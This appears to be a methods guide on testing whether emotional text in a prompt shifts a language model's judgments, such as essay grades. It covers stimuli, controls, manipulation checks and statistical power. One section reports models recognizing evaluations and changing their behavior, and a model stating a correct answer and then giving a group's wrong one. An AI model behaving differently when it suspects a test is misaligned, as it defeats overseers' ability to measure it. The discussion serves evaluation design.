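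*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) is a field study of juvenile court decisions in one US state from 1996 to 2012. When a prominent college football team lost a game it had been expected to win, judges gave longer sentences the following week. Black defendants bore most of the increase, and the effect came from judges who had studied at the team's university. If emotion caused the increase, this is an effect of incidental emotion on decisions with real consequences, since a football result has nothing to do with a teenager's offense.

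Nobody measured the judges' moods. Disappointment is a plausible explanation, given the pattern among the university's graduates, and Eren and Mocan found no signs that defendants or lawyers had behaved differently. A more basic limit is that a strong team has few upset losses in 17 seasons. Although the study covers a very large number of sentences, the estimate depends on those few games, and anything else that happened in the same weeks could affect it. Unexpected wins had no effect, which may mean that losses hurt more than wins please, but testing both also gave the researchers more than one chance to find an effect.

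### How defenders explain the null results

A replication can fail even when the effect is real, most simply because the induction was too weak to produce the emotion. A manipulation check can test for this. A weak induction is a somewhat plausible explanation for the weather survey results, but it doesn't explain the disgust results. Manipulation checks showed that the inductions worked in almost all the studies in Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis, and participants in the drink replications plainly found the herbs disgusting.

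Defenders have also argued that an induction can be too strong. In a pilot study, Schnall and colleagues had people plunge an arm into a disgusting goo and found no effect on moral judgment. They suggested that people discounted their disgust because its source was so obvious. Landy and Goodwin doubt that obviousness matters this much, because a horrible drink is just as obvious a source and produced one of the largest effects among the studies they collected.

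With these replies, defenders of the argument can explain away any null result by saying that the induction was too weak if people felt little, or that people noticed the source of the feeling and discounted it if they felt a lot. The argument becomes testable only when its defenders say in advance how strong the feeling should be, or when researchers find out who noticed the source.

At the end of the session, Ghelfi and colleagues asked people what they thought the study was about, and classified the answers of 933 participants. About 58% had no idea that the drink was supposed to affect their judgments. These participants gave harsher ratings after the bitter drink than after water (72.4 against 67.9, p = 0.018). Participants who had guessed at least part of the purpose gave less harsh ratings after the bitter drink than after water (70.4 against 74.0), but that difference was not significant.

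This looks like discounting, and it is the defenders' best evidence from these replications. But naive participants gave almost the same ratings after the bitter drink (72.4) as after the punch (72.2). The people who remained naive in the bitter and water groups may also have been different sorts of people, because about 61% of the bitter group had suspicions, compared with 39% of the water group. In addition, the question came after participants had rated their drinks, and rating them may have given the purpose away. Telling a randomly chosen half of the participants about the source would avoid both problems.

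The remaining defense is that the effect exists only in some people or for some judgments. Researchers have tested several versions of this:

- **Bodily awareness.** Schnall and colleagues found stronger effects in people attentive to their bodies. Johnson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a 2016 replication and, as Ghelfi and colleagues report, did not find it.
- **Purity.** Disgust might matter most for offenses such as incest or eating a pet. Landy and Goodwin found no difference between these and other offenses (p = 0.82). Olatunji and colleagues, in a second experiment, did find that people with a hand in imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity offenses than for others.
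- **Politics.** The original drink study reported an enormous effect among conservatives (*d* = 2.21), but it had only 19 of them. The replications could compare 142, and their estimate against water was 0.21, with an interval from −0.58 to 1.00. That is too wide to settle the matter.

Other studies have reported the disgust effect only in people who have poor control of their attention, have trouble telling their emotions apart, or are low in mindfulness. Any of these moderators could be real, but a researcher who divides participants in enough ways will eventually find a group that shows the effect by chance. A moderator is therefore credible only after someone has specified it in advance and tested it on new people. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* still treats it as unclear whether incidental disgust has a replicable effect on moral judgment, and whether any such effect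 is specific to disgust.

### Lessons for testing a model

Someone testing a language model can make the same mistakes faster. A psychology experiment can take a semester, but a person with access to a model can try fifty emotional messages in an afternoon and report only the three that changed the grades. Researchers can guard against this by writing down, before the test, which emotion should change which judgment, in which direction, and compared with what. Ghelfi and colleagues required the bitter drink to have a larger effect than both water and punch, so that a difference in flavor wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of disgust. The plan should also name any subgroups of interest, such as borderline essays, because an effect limited to some items is as easy to find afterwards in a model as in people.

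A test needs many emotional texts. If a grader reads one bereavement message a thousand times, the result is a precise estimate of that message's effect, which might depend on its mention of a hospital or its apologetic tone. The thousand runs also all come from the same model, so they are not like a thousand people. Tests of moral verdicts need particular care with stories that involve wrongdoing. A text about a cruel landlord introduces disapproval as well as anger, much as the film clip with the addict did.

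The manipulation check should run in a separate session, because asking the grader how sad a message is just before it grades an essay could draw its attention to the message and change the grade. Human readers or a fresh copy of the model can rate the texts. The check matters because a null result means little if the texts were never recognizably sad.

Finally, the test should be able to detect a small effect. An experiment on people needs about 1,300 participants in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, the overall average in the disgust experiments. A model might be more or less susceptible than people, and the human figures don't show which. But if grades had a standard deviation of ten, the four-point drop in the bereavement example would be an effect of 0.4, more than three times the human average. A test built to catch only drops of that size could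 miss an effect as large as that average.

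## Writing the emotional text and its controls

The bereaved student's message and the seminar question from the grading example would make poor test materials. They differ in length, subject and purpose as well as emotion, and nobody has measured how sad the student's message is. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by starting with texts that many people have already rated for emotion.

### Choosing and filtering texts

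*IDEST* (Kaakinen, Werlen and colleagues, 2022) presents 250 short first-person stories, averaging 977 characters in English. Volunteers and researchers wrote the stories in six languages, and 573 native English speakers rated the translations for valence and arousal from 1 to 9. The most unpleasant story (valence 1.24) is about sexual abuse, and the most pleasant (7.88) is about an unexpected pay raise. Arousal is lowest for a story about cooking and highest for one about a snakebite.

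IDEST's valence ratings are more dependable than its arousal ratings. Differences between stories accounted for 59% of the variation in valence ratings, and differences between raters for only 3%. For arousal, differences between raters accounted for more of the variation (22%) than differences between stories (16%), so a researcher who needs calm and intense texts should collect new ratings. IDEST also has few neutral stories and doesn't record specific emotions, so a story with a low valence score could be sad or frightening.

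For models that accept images, *Introducing the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS)* (Kurdi, Lozano and Banaji, 2016) provides 900 images that 822 people in the United States rated from 1 to 7. Each person rated only valence or only arousal, so that one judgment would not affect the other. *Replacing the Classics?* later confirmed that people rate the pleasant, neutral and unpleasant images differently. OASIS has no ratings for specific emotions, but the *Library of AI-Generated Affective Images (LAI-GAI)* has 847 images meant to evoke 12 emotional states.

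These ratings don't show whether a text is relevant to the judgment. Shaw and colleagues, who used both collections, removed IDEST stories that might excuse someone's conduct, taught a moral lesson or changed mood partway through. They also removed OASIS images of people, animals and extreme scenes such as a nuclear explosion. A test of grading or loan decisions must also exclude any text that supplies evidence about the case, such as a complaint about plagiarism in the same course.

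Filtering by hand can miss problems. Shaw and colleagues kept an unpleasant story in which a foul-smelling drunk outside a train station grabs the reader's sleeve, while one of their pleasant stories describes a quiet breakfast alone. Like the film clip in the disgust experiments, the unpleasant story may introduce disapproval of a person as well as disgust.

### Neutral text, baseline and positive control

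Each emotional text needs a neutral control of the same length and form, in the same place. If a sad email comes before the essay in one condition, a neutral email should come before it in the other. A neutral encyclopedia entry would change the type of document as well as the emotion.

Chun and Elkins kept their neutral passages within 10% of the length of the emotional ones but did not match their subject. In the mortgage case, the emotional passage was about housing insecurity and the neutral one about something unrelated, such as a botanical garden. A difference between the two conditions could have come from the emotion or from the mention of housing. This matters little for their study, which found almost no difference, but it would weaken a study that found a large one.

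A closer control keeps the same writer, topic and request, and changes only what makes the text emotional. Even then, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that changing one detail can also change unstated background assumptions. For example, a student whose dog has died may seem more likely to have missed class than one whose dog went for a walk. Repeating the comparison with several topics makes it less likely that one such assumption explains the whole result.

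The control must also actually be neutral. One of Shaw and colleagues' neutral stories is about brushing out an "amazing hairdo" after a party, which sounds fairly pleasant. Neutral texts also tend to be calmer than emotional ones. Kaakinen and colleagues found that arousal rose toward both ends of the valence scale, so comparing sad stories with neutral ones may also mean comparing intense stories with calm ones.

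The baseline, in which the model judges the item with no added text, shows how much of a shift comes from adding any text. Across Shaw and colleagues' clear-cut moral cases, one small Llama model chose the moral action about 30 percentage points less often after unpleasant stories than at baseline, but neutral stories alone lowered the rate by about 21 points. Zhao and colleagues compared emotional sentences only with a prompt that had no added sentence, so their design can't separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of an extra sentence.

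A positive control changes a fact that should alter the verdict. Chun and Elkins raised the mortgage applicant's credit score to 700, above the cutoff, so the right decision became approval. Across their cases, models passed this check 82.2% of the time. Without a positive control, a model that denied every application would appear unaffected by hardship stories.

A change to the essay worth three or four points would show that the test can detect a shift as small as the one researchers are looking for. Deleting half the essay would show only that the grader detects large changes. Researchers can also put a relevant correction where the emotional text would go, such as a note that the rubric now requires a bibliography. If the grade doesn't change, the model may be ignoring that part of the context, and a null result for emotion would apply only to text placed there.

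### Varying the emotion, and using enough texts

A basic test compares pleasant, unpleasant and neutral texts. It should also separate anger, fear and sadness, because research on people gives reason to expect these unpleasant emotions to have different effects. Researchers using IDEST would have to ask raters which emotion each story expresses.

Intensity is harder to change by itself. Zhao and colleagues used "I am sad," "I am very sad" and "I am extremely sad," which keeps everything else constant but makes only a slight difference. Chun and Elkins wrote passages at three levels of emotional intensity, each in an eloquent and a fragmented style, for six versions per case. Varying the style separately helps show whether a model responds to the emotion or to good writing. Researchers can also use rated materials to cross valence with arousal. OASIS, for example, has 392 calm pleasant images,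 197 intense pleasant ones, 166 calm unpleasant ones and 145 intense unpleasant ones.

Each combination of conditions, or cell, should have at least ten texts, the number Shaw and colleagues used for each valence. Running one text many more times is no substitute. Suppose a researcher compares two cells for one essay, with *k* different texts in each cell and *n* runs per text. If the texts are independent, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical size from chance alone, is

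$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(\sigma_t^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}\right)}$$

where σ_t is how much the effects of individual texts vary within a cell and σ_r is how much the grade varies between runs of the same prompt. More runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose individual texts shift a grade with a standard deviation of three points, for reasons unrelated to emotion. With one sad text and one neutral text, the typical chance difference is about 4.2 points, even after a million runs. That is as large as the drop in the bereavement example. With ten texts in each cell, it falls to about 1.3 points. Ten is a minimum, and ten rewordings of the same bereavement would count as little more than one text.

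### Where the text goes and whose emotion it is

Emotional text can go in the system prompt, an earlier turn of the conversation, a retrieved document or the same field as the case. In the system prompt, it appears among the operator's instructions, so a model may interpret a sad passage as a cue about tone. A retrieved document usually has a title or source that distinguishes it from the case. Text in the same field as the case has no such label, so the model has to infer which parts belong to the case.

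Putting the emotional text in an earlier turn imitates batch grading, but the model's reply to it also stays in the context. If the model offers condolences in one condition and gives only a room number in another, the conditions differ by two messages instead of one. Researchers can prevent this by using the same prewritten reply in every condition. That reply may seem cold after a sad message, so a second version of the test could let the model reply freely.

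Studies differ in where they place the emotional story. Chun and Elkins kept it separate from the case facts in their main test, but in a further test included it among the facts as an applicant's statement. Shaw and colleagues put it in the user's message when the model had to choose an action, but in the system prompt when the model had to judge someone else, so any difference in results between the two tasks could come from the placement. A practical test should start with the story where it would appear in the real system, then move it while keeping the task the same.

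Whose emotion it is matters even more. Suppose a model is asked to grade an essay, and the context includes the sentence "My father died on Monday and I can't concentrate." If a stranger wrote the sentence, the emotion is incidental to grading the essay. If the essay's author wrote it, the emotion is integral to deciding whether to waive a late penalty, and leniency may be right. It is still incidental to the grade itself if the rules allow only the quality of the essay to count. If the teacher requesting the grade wrote it, a softer verdict would be closer to sycophancy.

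Most of the study designs that researchers could borrow attribute the emotion to someone involved in the task. In Zhao and colleagues' prompts, it belongs to the user, and in Chun and Elkins's cases, to the person seeking the decision. Shaw and colleagues rewrote first-person stories to be about "you," which attributes the emotion to the judge or to the person whose choice the model is imagining. Kaakinen and colleagues note research suggesting that "you" can involve readers more than "I" does, so rewritten stories need new ratings. To test the grading example, researchers would have to attribute the emotion to a stranger.

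### Checking that the emotion came through

A manipulation check asks people or a model to rate the valence and arousal of each text. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had six models imagine scenes that would cause happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. Each model rated the result for valence, from −1 to 1, and arousal, from 0 to 1, with 40 runs per emotion. All six placed the emotions in roughly the right regions, but anger and sadness overlapped in Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini. Ho and colleagues left those two models out of the main experiment because an "anger" condition is hard to interpret in a model that rates anger and sadness alike.

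This check shows that a model can recognize an emotion in text, but not that the emotion affected its judgment. In Ho and colleagues' main experiment, the remaining models distinguished the emotions, yet emotion had no significant average effect on their choices in a gambling game. A failed check doesn't rule out an effect either, because a text's vocabulary might shift a grade even if the model rates the text as neutral.

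Asking a model how it feels instead of how a text sounds is unlikely to solve this. Before collecting the OASIS ratings, Kurdi and colleagues asked some people to rate the images themselves and others to rate their own reactions, and found no significant difference between the two sets of ratings. A model's report of its own state could just as easily describe what it has read. The only way to tell whether the emotional text had an effect is to compare the model's judgment after reading it with its judgment after the neutral control.

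### Models that play along or recognize a test

In a demand effect, participants work out what the experimenter expects and do it. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists keeping such effects small as one of the principles it takes from human experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne in which the expected effect appeared only in people who could state the hypothesis.

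Some prompts invite a demand effect. Ho and colleagues presented the imagined scene as the model's own account of its situation, to encourage it to adopt the emotion and to avoid replies such as "I do not have emotions." A model that then makes reckless choices might only be acting angry. In Shaw and colleagues' action tasks, the story about "you" is followed by "Later," a dilemma, and a question about what you would do. One model, Qwen3-4B, reasoned that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have left the user in a bad mood. It was predicting how an irritated person would act rather than judging more harshly itself. For a grading test, the prompt should ask only for the grade, without telling the model to imagine or feel anything.

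*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much naming an experiment in the prompt can change the result. The study adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. Some prompts presented this as a routine group task and others named the experiment. With the original task, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never conformed in the routine version but conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. It would state the correct answer in its explanation and then give the group's answer instead. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either version.

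Bose also replaced the lines with invented symbols, to reduce the chance that a model was repeating a result from its training data. Conformity in the named version fell to 39.2%. Researchers can use both comparisons to test emotional text, by telling the model in one condition that the study is about mood and grading, and by writing new stories alongside published ones. If grades shift only when the model is told the study's purpose, it is probably acting out the expected result. But naming the effect might also work as an instruction to produce it.

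A model may recognize a test without being told. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones, and 24 did better than chance. The best model scored 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers included real conversations with test-like formatting and tests with casual formatting, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models judged mainly by format. The largest of the 37 models had 32 billion parameters, so the scores may understate what the strongest current models can do.

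A model that recognizes the test might act out the emotion, which would create a false effect, or grade more carefully because it suspects a test of bias, which would hide a real one. Telling the model that the case is real doesn't restore normal behavior. Nayan and colleagues added different statements to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. Average compliance was 18.0% with the original requests, 13.2% with an added mention of a grader and 12.2% with an added statement that the situation was real.

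A test is better if it looks like ordinary work, with the layout, names and small errors of the real system. Well-known stimuli are risky because models can recognize a test by recalling it from training, as *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes. IDEST and OASIS are public, so researchers can use them to decide what counts as mildly or strongly unpleasant, then write new texts and have people rate those.

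Researchers can also check whether the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) has a rubric that scores confident statements that a situation is a test higher than hesitant ones. The absence of such statements is weaker evidence, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models and could partly separate test prompts from real ones in all of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, but it still calls recognition a blind spot of any behavioral test. The emotional text may itself raise suspicion, so dropping the runs that mention a test could leave runs that are no longer comparable between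 conditions. The unsuspecting participants in the bitter-drink replications may likewise not have been comparable.

### A worked example

Suppose a university wants to know whether another student's email affects the grade for the essay on the First World War. The email goes in an earlier turn of the conversation, as it would in batch processing. Here is one set of three messages:

| Version | Message before the essay |
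|---|---|
| Sad | Hi, this is Priya from the Tuesday group. My dog died on Sunday after a long illness, and the house feels horribly empty. I keep crying when I see her leash by the door. Could you tell me which room Thursday's seminar is in? |
| Happy | Hi, this is Priya from the Tuesday group. My dog came home on Sunday after a long illness, and the house feels wonderfully alive. I keep smiling when I see her leash by the door. Could you tell me which room Thursday's seminar is in? |
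| Neutral | Hi, this is Priya from the Tuesday group. My dog went out on Sunday after an early lunch, and the house has a new doormat. I usually hang up her leash by the door. Could you tell me which room Thursday's seminar is in? |

The messages have 44 or 45 words each and share a sender, subject and request. In all three conditions, the same reply follows the message and gives only the room number. The essay comes next, with a different student's name on it. For the baseline, the model grades the essay with no earlier message. For the positive control, it reads the neutral message and then a version of the essay without the paragraph that answers a counterargument, which is worth five points on the rubric.

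Before running the test, the university asks five experienced graders who don't know its purpose to audit the messages for relevance. Each grader sees the rubric, the essay and one message at a time, and answers five questions:

- Does the message contain any fact about the essay or its author?
- Could it excuse a weakness in the essay?
- Does it describe conduct that deserves praise or blame?
- Does it suggest how strict the grader should be?
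- Should a careful grader change the mark after reading it?

The university decides in advance to rewrite any message that gets two or more "yes" answers to any question. Suppose that in an early draft, Priya's dog died the night before the essay was due, and the essay had no name on it. Two graders point out that Priya might be the author. If so, her grief could explain a rushed conclusion, and the emotion would no longer be clearly incidental. The university fixes this by removing the deadline and naming another student as the author. It makes the same changes to all three versions, then has the graders check them again.

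A separate group rates the messages for valence and arousal. Each version should fall within Shaw and colleagues' limits for its category. If the neutral version scores 6.5 because people like dogs, it counts as positive and needs rewriting. The university then writes at least nine more sets on other subjects, such as a lost bag, a sister's exam results or a broken bicycle, so that each version has at least ten texts. To test anger or fear, it would add versions for those emotions to each set and ask raters to name the emotion.

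In a hypothetical experiment, the average grade is 72 at baseline, 70 after the neutral messages, 68 after the sad ones and 70 after the happy ones. The sad messages lower the grade by four points from baseline, but two of those points come from having any message at all. If the essay without the counterargument scores 65 after the neutral messages, that five-point drop shows that the grader can also respond to a real difference in the essay.

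## Measuring a shift and telling it from noise

In that hypothetical experiment, the average grade was two points lower after the sad messages than after the neutral ones. Sadness could have caused the gap, but so could run-to-run variation in how the model grades the same essay, or quirks in the ten messages the university happened to write. To tell whether sadness had an effect, researchers need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

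### Four measures of a shift

Pass/fail verdicts make the arithmetic simplest. Let $p_i^E$ be the probability that the model fails essay *i* after emotional text, and $p_i^N$ the probability that it fails the same essay after neutral text. For *n* essays,

$$\text{signed shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^E - p_i^N\right) \qquad \text{absolute shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,p_i^E - p_i^N\right|$$

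If a sad message raises one essay's chance of failing from 40% to 60% and lowers another's from 60% to 40%, the average signed shift is zero and the average absolute shift is 20 percentage points. For numerical grades, the shifts are calculated from average grades instead of probabilities.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared machine ratings of sentences with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Two older sentiment classifiers made larger errors on individual sentences than the LLM judges did, but had a smaller average bias (0.05 and 0.02 points, against 0.07) because their overestimates and underestimates canceled out.

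A signed shift should also be measured in the same direction in every condition. Temkit measured movement toward "no" after histories of mostly "no" or balanced verdicts, but movement toward "yes" after mostly "yes" histories. The averages were, in that order, −0.113, −0.101 and +0.053. By this scoring, "no" became less likely after all three kinds of history, by about 11, 10 and 5 percentage points, yet Temkit describes the overall result as a push toward "no". Measuring the change in the probability of "no" in every condition would have prevented this confusion.

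The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict differs between two conditions:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i^E \neq y_i^N\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the verdict on item *i*, and the bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. The verdict can be a single answer or the majority answer across several runs, and researchers should report which they used, because the two give different rates.

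Cohen's *h* compares two proportions on a scale that makes differences near 0% or 100% count for more:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

A rise from 50% to 53% gives an *h* of 0.06, while a rise from 2% to 5% gives 0.17. The second rise is easier to detect, because verdicts vary less from run to run when the model nearly always gives the same one. It may also matter more, since it more than doubles the number of failures. Percentage points are easier to interpret, so a study that reports *h* should also report the two proportions.

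### Reading probabilities or sampling answers

If the model gives its verdict in its first word and its provider reveals token probabilities, researchers can calculate the chance of a "fail" from one call. They add up the probabilities of the different spellings ("Fail", "fail") and divide by the total for "pass" and "fail" together. Estimating that chance as precisely by sampling would take thousands of answers.

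*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how much the variance of an average score falls, compared with scoring one sampled answer per question, when the questions' probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Scoring each question by its probability removes two thirds of the variance. Averaging two sampled answers per question removes one third, and averaging six removes five ninths.

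This method doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final word then depends on the reasoning, which changes from run to run. Researchers have to sample many complete answers for each item, including the reasoning. The same applies to agents, whose verdict may come after a dozen steps.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most probable token every time. A sad message that raises the chance of failing from 20% to 45% would then leave the verdict unchanged, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% would reverse the verdict. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, a temperature of zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and running each question again doesn't reduce that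 variance. A test should use the temperature of the system it is meant to represent.

### Absolute shifts without any effect

Imagine a model that is completely undecided about every essay and fails each one half the time, whatever text comes first. A researcher samples ten verdicts per essay after sad text and ten after neutral text. One essay fails six times and then four times, another three times and then five. The signed differences average out to about zero, but the absolute differences can't cancel. With *m* runs per condition, their expected average is

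$$\frac{1}{4^m}\binom{2m}{m} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi m}}$$

For ten runs, this comes to 17.6 points, so a paper could report that emotional text moved the average verdict by 18 points when it had no effect.

Increasing the number of essays from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the signed shift from about 2.2 points to about 0.2, but the average absolute shift stays near 18 points. The absolute shift shrinks only with more runs per essay, and it shrinks slowly, still averaging 5.6 points with 100 runs per condition.

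Flip rates have the same problem. If the model fails an essay with probability *p* in both conditions, two single verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when *p* is 50% and 18% when *p* is 90%. Taking the majority verdict of several runs in each condition reduces the flip rate in the second case but not the first, because when *p* is exactly 50%, the majority verdict is equally likely to be a pass or a fail however many runs are used.

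To measure the noise, the university would write a second set of neutral messages, run it on the same essays the same number of times, and calculate the absolute shift and flip rate between the two neutral sets. If the sad messages differ from the first neutral set by 19 points and the two neutral sets differ from each other by 18, nearly all of the apparent effect is noise. If the sad messages differ by 27 points instead, they are affecting the judgments, provided the 9-point gap is larger than resampling the essays and messages would produce.

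A simpler check is to run the same text twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this method to study changes caused by fine-tuning. Each of 40 model configurations answered the same questions about self-interest in two independent samples. The samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, in line with the 5% expected by chance. This check measures the noise between runs, while comparing two different neutral texts also captures the noise from changing the wording, which is part of any comparison between sad and neutral messages.

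The same study found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Running all the sad messages on Monday and all the neutral ones on Tuesday could therefore create an apparent shift. Researchers should run the conditions in random order on the same system.

Another way to remove the noise is to split each essay's runs in half and calculate its signed shift in each half. The product of the two shifts, averaged across essays, estimates the average squared shift. Noise doesn't inflate this estimate, because the errors in the two halves are independent. If the text has no effect on any essay, the products average to about zero.

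### How many verdicts a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. At those levels, the smallest effect a test can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the false-positive risk and 0.84 for the power.

If a sad message raises the failure rate from 50% to 53%, detecting the change takes about 4,360 independent verdicts in each condition:

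$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}360$$

Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% takes about 560 verdicts per condition. Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of verdicts needed, so a shift of 1.5 points from 50% would need more than 17,000 per condition, four times as many as a shift of 3 points from 50%.

Pairing reduces these numbers. In a paired test, the model judges the same essays after both kinds of text, and the analysis uses the difference for each essay. Strong essays then no longer add noise by happening to fall in one condition. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works just as well for one model under two kinds of text. The number of items needed is

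$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_E^2/K + \sigma_N^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the smallest shift worth detecting and *K* is the number of runs per item in each condition. The σ² terms are the average variance between runs in the two conditions, and ω² is how much the true shift varies from item to item.

The next table applies this to a three-point shift, for essays whose failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. It doesn't account for clustering by message, and doing so would raise the requirements.

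| Design | Essays needed |
|---|---|
| Different essays in each condition, one verdict each | 4,360 per condition |
| Same essays in both conditions, one verdict each | 2,910 |
| Different essays in each condition, ten verdicts each | 1,740 per condition |
| Same essays in both conditions, ten verdicts each | 290 |
| As above, but true shifts vary by 10 points (standard deviation) | 380 |
| Same essays, probabilities read directly, true shifts vary by 10 points | 90 |

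Pairing removes the differences between essays but not the randomness of each verdict. The 290 essays still require 2,900 verdicts in each condition, and if the verdicts on every essay split exactly 50/50, pairing would not reduce the number needed at all. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation in a model's answers to the same question prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. It reports that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller, especially when prediction noise is larger than data noise and researchers can average it out.

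Testing several emotions on several judgments raises the risk of false positives. Twenty independent tests with a 5% threshold produce one false positive on average when emotional text has no effect. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for this across every comparison, not just the ones a user wants to report. One of its options, Holm's procedure, requires the smallest of twenty p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

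### Repeated items and repeated texts

The calculations above assume independent verdicts, but verdicts on the same essay tend to be similar, as do verdicts after the same message. Miller found that on one reading benchmark, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Temkit's data provide a worked case. The study has 8,387 bias scores, each comparing a model's verdicts on one item after a particular history with its verdicts in a fresh conversation. But those scores come from only 63 items, or about 133 scores per item. The intraclass correlation (ICC), here the share of the variance that comes from differences between items, is 0.066. A standard formula called the design effect converts these numbers into an effective sample size:

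$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}} = \frac{8{,}387}{1+132\times 0.066} \approx 870$$

where *m* is the number of scores per item. A correlation of 0.066 sounds negligible, but it multiplies the variance of the average by almost ten, because each item appears so often.

Temkit used the items for this calculation because their ICC was larger than the models' ICC of 0.026. But there are only 12 models, with about 700 scores each, and for them the same formula gives an effective sample of about 440. Allowing for items and models together leaves about 300. Clustering by item is enough to describe these 12 models, but generalizing to other models requires treating the 12 as a sample too, and a small one. Temkit's average effect of *d* = −0.17 would still be distinguishable from zero with 300 independent observations, though by a much smaller margin than the reported p-value of less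 than 10⁻⁵³ suggests.

A test of emotional text has to account for both the items and the texts. For the university's ten message sets, a suitable model for the grade is

$$y = \alpha + \beta E + u_i + v_i E + w_s + t_s E + \varepsilon$$

where *E* is 1 for the sad version and 0 for the neutral one. The term $u_i$ allows essay *i* to be better or worse than average, and $w_s$ allows message set *s* to raise or lower grades in both versions. The terms $v_i$ and $t_s$ allow the effect of sadness to differ between essays and between message sets, and ε is the noise in each run. Statisticians call these varying terms random effects, because they treat the essays and messages as samples from larger populations. The average effect of sadness is β.

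If the model grades all *I* essays with all *S* message sets, *R* times per version, the standard error of β is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{S}+\frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{ISR}}$$

Suppose the effect of sadness has a standard deviation of four points between essays and three points between message sets, and grades have a standard deviation of five points between runs. With 100 essays, ten message sets and five runs of each combination, the standard error of the average effect is 1.03 points. Doubling the essays reduces it only to 0.99, while doubling the message sets instead reduces it to 0.78.

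Leaving out $t_s$ would give a standard error of about 0.41 for the same data. The two-point drop after sad messages would then look highly significant, even though it could easily come from the ten stories. A simple safeguard is to average all the grades for each message set, calculate the ten sad-minus-neutral differences, and run an ordinary t-test on them.

Researchers can also keep the ordinary average and correct its standard error for clustering. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares this approach with a random-effects model that has one random term per cluster. The two agree when clusters are alike. If some clusters contain near-duplicates and others don't, the correction works directly from the data, while the random-effects model relies on one pooled figure for all clusters. A large disagreement between the two suggests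 that the clusters are uneven.

### Items that always get the same verdict

A real effect can go undetected if the model is already nearly certain. Suppose a sad message raises the log-odds of failing an essay by 0.5, where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) and *p* is the probability of failing. A 50% chance of failing rises to 62%, a 1% chance to 1.6%, and a 0.1% chance to less than 0.2%. The shift in log-odds is the same each time, but ten runs per condition could reveal it only for the first essay.

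A test made up of clear passes and clear fails can therefore find no shift even in a model that emotional text influences. The result is still useful if real cases are equally clear, but it is weak evidence about borderline ones. Some statistical software makes this problem worse by reporting no uncertainty when all the answers match. Chun and Elkins tested a loan applicant who only just met every threshold, and all 318 usable responses approved the loan. Their method repeatedly resamples the observed answers, which were all identical, so it gave a 95% interval from 0.0 to 0.0. With about 159 responses per condition, the true rate of denial in either condition could still be close to 2%.

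Researchers should therefore sort items by how uncertain the model is at baseline, and report the shift for each group. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 when the model always gives the same verdict and 1 when it is evenly split. The model's own verdicts are a better guide than human opinion about which items are hard. In Temkit's data, the models gave the same answer every time at baseline for 79% of the cases built on items that Temkit had labeled ambiguous.

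Sorting items by baseline entropy has two problems. First, ten identical verdicts don't prove certainty, because they are compatible with up to a 26% chance of the other answer. Second, if researchers use the same ten runs to sort the items and to calculate the shift, an essay that passed all ten times by luck will seem to get worse in the next condition. Using half of the baseline runs for sorting and the other half for measuring avoids the second problem.

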